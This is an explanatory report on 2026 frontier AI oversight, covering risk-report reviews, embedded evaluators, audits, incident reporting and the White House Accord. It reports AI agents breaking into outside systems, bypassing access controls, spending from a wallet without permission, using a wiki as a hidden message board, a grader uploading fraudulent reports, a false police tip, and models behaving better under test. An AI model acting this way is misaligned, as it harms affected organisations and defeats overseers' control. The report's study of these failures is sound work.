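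Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its policy. In February 2026, it added more ways to report and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route helps because an employee often sees only part of a decision and can't tell whether a colleague got the necessary approval. Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who hold its regular internal clearance, so a fair number of people can notice if the public version is misleading. The weakness of any internal channel is that the company judges the complaint. An employee who finds the answer inadequate has to go to a regulator or, with less legal protection, to the press.

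### Outside reviews of risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, has done most of the published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, it read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed both the argument and the redactions (METR, 2026). Readers of a public version can't tell whether the missing passages matter.

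A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still reject its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR published its original review beside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded.

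The private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gave more detail than the public one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it probably left readers thinking that Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was.

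METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that its AI research threshold had been met. The review may have influenced that determination, but Anthropic gave other reasons for it.

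Publication terms have varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better terms in October. The veto still matters because readers might not learn of a review that a company had blocked.

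Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external review of a Risk Report, so management no longer has sole control over whether a review takes place. The Trust can also approve or reject the company's choice of reviewer. These powers go beyond the policy's narrow requirement for outside review, but they have an effect only if the trustees use them.

Other developers have accepted some outside review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies are easier to compare because they took part in the same exercise, though each had volunteered.

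### Audits of whole companies

A review of one report covers only what the company chose to write about. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants auditors to examine the company itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as a nonprofit think tank that is trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

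*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers, proposes that an auditor verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need deep, secure access to non-public information. The proposal's four AI Assurance Levels are meant to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. The Decoder compares this to outside testing in January 2026, when testers had only restricted access to models. At the highest level, auditors work continuously and use methods designed to succeed even if the developer tries to deceive them.

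Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this danger of deception the "Volkswagen problem." Volkswagen installed software in its cars that recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could likewise give auditors a specially prepared model, or a model could behave better when it detected a test. This is one reason to audit organizations. An auditor with access to training records and internal messages is more likely to discover that the tested model differs from the one in use, and can also see whether managers acted on a bad result.

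In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, says she thinks talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one to auditing procedure. An auditor could check today whether a test finished before a launch and whether the person with authority approved the result.

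The Decoder reports that by January AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. AVERI's funding gives it a milder conflict of interest than it would give an auditor, because AVERI designs audits and does not judge particular companies. An auditor that adopts AVERI's methods would do better to follow METR's rule.

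According to Fortune (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. This addresses part of the cost of outside testing, but someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. An evaluator who arrives just before a release sees only the finished model and the company's account of it.

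Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Syzov's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the METR team's six members laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

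Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may publicly criticize a redaction as long as it does not reveal the content. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into each category, so the redactions could still be broad.

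A company's right to redact can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one in the October terms. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, perhaps even on safety grounds, but the same information shows how close Anthropic is to its threshold. The public got an outsider's verdict but had to take most of the evidence on trust. METR did at least have the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material,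 and it did so.

The companies had originally sought more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded staff might carry secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, company employees would have observed the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second seems a modest condition for access, but an observer could make staff reluctant to speak openly. The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

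Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture as an evaluator, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier. METR accepts no money from AI companies but acknowledges that it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them for its research.

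Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. He writes that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR has disclosed these ties itself, and its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that they have not silenced it. METR also secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should help with staffing.

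Gyges's point that the company can revoke the evaluators' authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could remove this weakness if the law also protected their position. Anthropic has given itself until December 15, 2026, to propose how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

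### Who can overrule the chief executive

An evaluator can report that a company has broken its own standard, but only someone with power over the managers can make them comply. At most listed companies, that power ultimately belongs to the shareholders. Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026, gives public shareholders almost none of that power, according to a Fortune article that month on the company's share structure.

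The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven founders, including Amodei, jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing this vote. They lose control only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

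Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders. This protects the safety policy from shareholders angry about a delayed release, but it also means they cannot overrule the founders for taking too much risk. That leaves the trust as the main check on the founders. It could enforce the policy without owning any shares, by electing directors willing to refuse a release or replace the chief executive. But electing directors is a slow way to influence a launch a week away. The trust's power has no end date, though the company's rules allow it to be amended, so the conditions for amending it matter as much as the power.

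### How gaps come to light

Reviewers can find weak arguments and missing approvals by reading a company's documents, but someone has to test a safeguard to find out whether it works in practice. In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) describes METR's October review, which found that OpenAI's internal monitoring had incomplete coverage. OpenAI has since extended that coverage.

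Both companies had agreed to these tests. A developer that never invites outsiders to attack its safeguards will have fewer published flaws than one that does, so a lack of published flaws is poor evidence that the safeguards work.

### A checklist for outsiders

Outsiders usually see the standard and the release, but not the decision that connects them. The following evidence would help show whether the standard affected that decision.

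- The dates of the last test result, the approval and the launch. If the approval came before the result, the test cannot have affected it. For a model that the company used internally first, the relevant launch date is the start of internal use.
- The name or position of the person who approved the release, and of anyone who could have refused. It is a bad sign if all of them are responsible for revenue.
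- A release that someone refused, delayed or restricted, with the rule that required it. Anthropic's six-week training delay would not qualify, because no rule in its policy required it.
- The record of exceptions, or at least the number of waivers and how long they lasted. If a company reports none after a year of frequent launches, it may simply not be recording them.
- The policy's change history, set beside the test results of the same months. A threshold that moved shortly before a model would have reached it deserves an explanation.
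- The original version of any outside review, the company's changes in response, and the terms on redaction and veto. The most informative reviews are those in which the reviewer disagreed and the company then changed a safeguard or a plan, and not just the wording of a report.
- The number of staff reports that the company received, investigated and upheld, and what it changed as a result.
- Any occasion on which the board or trust rejected a proposal, requested a review or turned down a reviewer.
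- The end date of each evaluator's engagement, and who ended it. An evaluator who leaves soon after a critical finding should be free to explain why.

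## Sharing threats and incidents with competitors and the public

A method that defeats one model's safeguards may work on competitors' models too. The company that discovers it can warn the others, but this means admitting a weakness to them and perhaps to regulators. Companies also have to decide when to tell the public, or a victim, that one of their models has done something it should not have.

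### Three different tasks

Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that produces instructions for a biological weapon. Warning other developers is information sharing, and it can happen before anyone misuses the jailbreak. If someone misuses it and people die, notifying the responsible authority is incident reporting. Closing the attacker's accounts, repairing the safeguard and helping the police are incident response.

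These distinctions come from *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief published in May 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which leading AI companies cooperate on safety. The Forum argues that a system built for sharing, reporting or response tends to do the other two badly. Sharing depends on trust, and everyone involved both gives and receives information. Reporting normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, because a law or an order requires it. If warning a competitor automatically created a duty to report to a regulator, companies would share less.

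The Forum also warns that an agency may lack the staff to act on the reports it receives, and that a short deadline can force a company to explain an incident before understanding it. A regulator could avoid the second problem by asking for the basic facts immediately and the cause later.

Companies have coordinated least on responding to incidents. The Forum describes a response led by the affected developer, with help from lawyers, technical consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies. Competitors have no set role, even though an attacker who loses access to one company's model can move to another's. A joint procedure would need at least an emergency contact at each company and an agreement on what to block while the facts are uncertain.

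### The Forum's sharing agreement

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. Experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

Before sharing information, a company must check that the agreement covers it. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats, such as the methods of a group trying to steal or manipulate a model. It also covers "capabilities of concern," meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks.

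The company can then share the information only with other members. In May 2026, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is looking into what it could share with governments.

Members exchange the information confidentially, under arrangements meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. The Forum describes these arrangements only in general terms, but it lists nine permitted uses of the information, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A competitor that learned of the jailbreak could therefore add it to its tests and retrain its filters, but presumably could not mention it in a sales pitch to the first company's customers.

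In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the first year of the information-sharing agreement in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum says the sharing has made members' models safer, but it doesn't give the number of warnings or name a safeguard that a member changed in response to a warning.

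None of the examples in the progress report is clearly a warning about a dangerous new ability. Companies have the strongest commercial reason to withhold this kind of warning, because it would show competitors what the next model can do. The Forum could publish yearly counts of warnings in each category, and how long members usually took to fix a problem, without helping attackers.

### Sharing information about copied models

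Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which cites Bloomberg. These attempts use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It lets a competitor build a similar system for much less money. OpenAI has warned the US government that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are distilling American models.

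Sharing this information could improve safety, because a copy may acquire some of the original model's dangerous abilities without its classifiers and account checks. But City AM describes the effort mainly as a defense of the companies' prices and revenue. Companies concerned mainly with safety would probably focus on the copying of dangerous abilities, such as advanced biology, and would also warn governments and smaller developers, while companies protecting revenue would pursue any large-scale copying, including that of ordinary coding or writing skills.

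The sharing probably serves both purposes, though commerce seems to be the stronger motive, judging by the public evidence. The Forum should therefore keep this exchange separate from its work on jailbreaks, since competitors invite more suspicion when they cooperate against a cheaper rival than when they warn one another about weapons instructions.

### How aviation collects near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

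The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a program for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others now send it about 100,000 reports a year.

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and climbs to the wrong altitude. If the pilot reports this to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their license, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The FAA can still record the violation. The protection applies only if the mistake was not deliberate and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about these to the authorities.

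NASA's analysts read the report and may call the pilot for more detail. They then return the part of the form with the pilot's name, stamped as proof of filing. They remove names, the airline and the exact date before adding the report to a public database. If the report points to a hazard, such as two navigation points with confusingly similar names, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

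Such alerts have led to many individual corrections, but their effect on accident rates is much harder to establish. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted better training and devices that warn pilots of nearby ground. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger because it rises when people become more willing to report. Pilots also have a special reason to report mistakes for which the FAA might punish them, since reporting gives them some protection. The evidence that this protection encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that reporting prevents crashes.

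### What would have to differ for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites NASA's system as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. Trout and colleagues want the US standards agency NIST to run a similar voluntary, anonymous database for AI, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Like NASA, NIST has technical staff and doesn't punish companies.

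Removing identities would be much harder in AI than in aviation, because only a handful of companies could have trained a particular kind of frontier model, while thousands of pilots could have climbed to the wrong altitude. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests replacing narrative accounts with categories broad enough that several reports fall into each one. This protects the company but removes much of the detail that another developer would need to find the same fault.

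Some AI reports would be dangerous to publish. A description of a working jailbreak helps attackers until developers fix the problem, so whoever receives the report would need to warn developers privately before informing the public.

The most important difference is that a pilot usually notices a near miss, while an AI developer may not. Agents take vast numbers of actions during tests, and employees don't watch most of them. People can't report events that nobody has detected, even if they are protected for reporting, so a system for AI would also have to require developers to search their records.

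### The incidents of 2026

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI created a public page for cases in which its models had misbehaved, partly in response to public pressure. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for such disclosures, along with six reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing an internal process for staff to report safety issues.

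By October 16, OpenAI's page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. An automated grader, a model that scores other models' work, did not consistently flag the behavior. Knowing about the grader's failure is useful to other developers, because a grader that rewards such behavior in training makes it more likely to happen again.

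| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10, by email to the agency |
| An OpenAI model spends money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use | June 26 | September | Mid-October, in a public report |
| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | July 18 | More than two months later | October 7, to the police |
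| An OpenAI grader tries to upload fraudulent reports | October 6 | Within ten days | By October 16, in a public report |

The Medicare agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released by the government to reconstruct what followed. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the prime minister complains that OpenAI took too long to reveal the breach.

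OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, during a review of billions of agent runs, and then at least another 29 to tell the agency. A deadline of 15 days from discovery, the period California allows for most reportable incidents, would have brought the email forward by at least two weeks, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents, so a regulator would need to combine it with a duty to search regularly.

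OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. If Australia had named one office to receive such reports at any hour, and OpenAI had known to write to it, they could have avoided most of the nine-day delay.

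The Philadelphia case was less serious but almost as slow. An Anthropic model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on a form for tips about unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a local television station in dating the tip to July 18, and reports that it does not seem to have diverted police resources. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic took more than two months to find the tip, so it waited at most about 19 days after finding it to tell the police. Better monitoring would have helped the police more than a stricter reporting deadline.

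Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several such cases without naming the organizations involved, partly at their request. Anthropic had notified each affected government agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. In some of the cases, a model worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. OpenAI labeled its hospital data case, in which an agent also bypassed access controls, "critical." The details may justify the difference, but without a common severity scale, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's cases were worse or its labels were stricter.

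The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events could serve as a model for rating AI incidents. It runs from 1 to 7, and an event that hurts nobody can still receive a rating if it weakened the plant's defenses. On a similar scale, the Medicare breach might rate low for harm and high for the failure of control.

Disclosure seems to have become faster, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single case. OpenAI published the October 6 case within ten days, whereas most earlier cases had taken months.

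### Choices in designing a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven design choices. The most basic is what counts as an incident. Others include who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report.

Incident databases differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts both harms and near misses, while the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm. Both rely heavily on news coverage or public submissions, so they can easily miss events that only a developer has seen. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. They also point out that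 nobody has settled whether the same failure in many places counts as one incident or many, so totals from different databases are hard to compare.

The Forum prefers a narrow definition of an incident for compulsory reporting, because too many minor reports could hide the important ones. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. That argument has some merit, but it also suits the companies that fund the Forum. If they shared near misses only through the Forum's channel, the public would not hear about them.

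A narrow definition of a reportable incident can miss cases like the Medicare breach, which caused no known injury. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) in September that existing US transparency laws would not cover events like OpenAI's recent ones. The Next Web notes that the German wiki incident did not fit neatly into either reporting category in the EU code of practice, security breaches or serious harm. A better compulsory rule would cover any case in which a model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not it does damage, because the owner needs to know in order to repair the system.

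Reports of such intrusions have to name the developer so that the victim can ask it for evidence. Anonymity is more useful for reports from employees and reports of near misses inside a company. Automated monitoring cannot replace these reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

An official channel can also go unused, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly on whether they have published records of specific AI incidents they received or handled since 2024.

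### The fear of legal exposure

A company that reports an incident creates a written admission that a regulator could use to justify a fine, or a victim's lawyers could use in court. The Forum argues that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of how concern about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting.

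In aviation, a duty to report coexists with protection for the person who reports. EU aviation rules require reports of certain events and encourage voluntary reports of others, but they also remove identities from reports and protect people from punishment for honest mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to bring two aviation principles into the EU's AI law: keeping reports separate from liability and giving investigations to an independent body. Without independent investigators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

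This reply is more convincing for employees than for companies. A pilot usually doesn't profit from an honest mistake, but a developer may have saved money by monitoring its agents poorly. If a developer could escape liability by filing a report, it would have less reason to prevent the next incident. A law could instead protect only the report, by barring courts from accepting it as evidence of fault. Victims could still use the developer's logs to prove their case, and regulators could still punish a company that failed to report.

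Companies would still face some legal risk, because a victim can learn from a report that it has a claim. Services Australia could not have repaired its portal or sought compensation while it was unaware of the breach. A law could remove this risk only by keeping victims uninformed.

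## Agreeing on common rules with competitors

A common protocol keeps careful companies from falling behind, but each member could still save money by secretly breaking it.

### Two companies and one precaution

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to take a precaution that costs $3 million. Each company that skips it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident. An accident would cost each company $40 million, whoever caused it, because customers and regulators would turn against both. Each skipped precaution therefore adds $2 million (5 percent of $40 million) to each company's expected losses.

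| Expected losses, in millions of dollars | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the precaution** | A loses 3, B loses 3 | A loses 5, B loses 2 |
| **A skips it** | A loses 2, B loses 5 | A loses 4, B loses 4 |

Company A is $1 million better off if it skips the precaution, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and expect to lose $4 million each, although they would lose only $3 million each if both took it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises because a company that skips the precaution saves its full cost, while half of the added risk falls on its competitor.

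If inspectors caught every company that skipped the precaution, a penalty of more than $1 million would make taking it cheaper than skipping it. If they caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million. Verification without a penalty doesn't solve the problem, because company A still does better by skipping the precaution even if it can see that company B is taking it.

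Verification makes conditional promises possible. If each company takes the precaution only when it can see the other doing so, neither can skip it alone, and they lose $3 million each if both take it or $4 million each if both skip it. Companies that face the decision every year can also threaten to stop cooperating. Cheating then saves $1 million in the first year and costs $1 million in every later year, so honesty pays if a company thinks the arrangement has at least an even chance of lasting another year each time. If the other company needs two years to notice the cheating, that chance has to be at least about 71 percent. Slow detection therefore makes agreements fragile, and so does a belief that one more year's lead would decide the race permanently.

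The example leaves out lost sales. If a company that skips the precaution takes $4 million of business from a careful rival, the penalty has to exceed $5 million instead of $1 million. An agreement can be worthwhile even if some competitors stay out, contrary to a common objection. With six companies and no lost sales, each loses $12 million if all of them skip the precaution. If just two take it, those two lose $11 million each. The objection is stronger when outsiders can take the members' customers.

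### Four routes to a common rule

Companies can adopt the same rule without agreeing to do so. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and writes that customers and the press sometimes encourage it, as recruits do. In the two-company example, rewards from these groups would lower the net cost of the precaution. If that cost fell below $2 million, both companies would take the precaution without an agreement.

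Imitation is quick and needs no negotiation, but it gives nobody the power to stop a company from dropping a practice later. Competitors are also likely to copy the cheap practices first. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

An industry forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum, can settle technical details that remain vague when companies simply copy each other's rules. Its members know the systems and can speak more frankly than they could in public. They also pay for the forum and can leave it, so it will struggle to adopt a rule that one of its large members dislikes. Neither xAI nor NVIDIA was a member of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2026.

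Formal standards bodies have stricter procedures. They usually invite anyone with a material interest, try to balance the different groups, answer objections in writing and allow appeals. This makes it harder for a few companies to write a rule that suits them. But an international standard commonly takes about three years, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time. The procedures can also fail. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

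A government can bring competitors together faster than a standards body can, and it can threaten to regulate them if they refuse. The US government has brought AI developers together twice, in 2023 and 2026, and the British and South Korean governments did so in 2024.

| Agreement | Companies | Main promises | Consequence of breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 in July 2023, 16 a year later | Test models before release, protect unreleased model weights, report on abilities and limits, help users recognize AI-made content | None in the text |
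| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | None in the text |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, an independent board committee | None announced |

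### What the 2026 Accord commits companies to

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on September 29, 2026, after a meeting at the White House. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier agreements, did not sign. The Accord's name reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence." He ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

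The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Under the first of its "four layers of controls and audits," each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

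The layers closely resemble the three lines of defence in banking, with an outsider and a board committee added. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The change is probably greatest for companies that had no regular outside assessor. Amodei has since written that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation, but an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the Accord's wording.

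None of the four layers specifies a level of danger at which a company has to stop. Each company chooses its own controls, so an auditor could find that weak controls were working as the company intended. The Seoul commitments went further by requiring thresholds and, in the extreme case, a halt.

Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Because the companies had a large part in writing the terms, they are more likely to comply, but they also probably left out anything that one of them found too burdensome.

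Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another. To do so, they would need to see what the others were doing. Under the Accord, the auditors' findings go to the audited company's board, and nothing in the four layers entitles a competitor or the public to read them. If OpenAI's auditor found a serious weakness, Google would have no reliable way to learn of it, so Google could not make its own conduct depend on OpenAI's. Publishing even a short version of each audit would bring the Accord much closer to the conditional promise in the two-company example.

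Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and he suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. But Duball (2026) reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the most obvious federal agency to pursue a company for a false public promise about safety because it can act against companies that deceive consumers.

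The threat of regulation was weak as well. The signatories accepted that it might make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law, but hours earlier Trump had promised never to stifle the technology. Companies have less reason to follow a voluntary rule when the government has said it will not impose a stricter one.

The effect of a safety warning depends heavily on the managers who receive it, as news from the same day illustrates. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the Accord's second layer would not have prevented the hacking if the executives had ignored it too. The board committee might have, if the team could have reached it without going through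 the executives.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the Accord as a start, but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu interprets this as a claim that the job was done. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices as models improve. If those meetings produce specific tests and limits, the Accord could matter more than its first page suggests.

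### Whether companies kept earlier promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments of 2023 into detailed criteria and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

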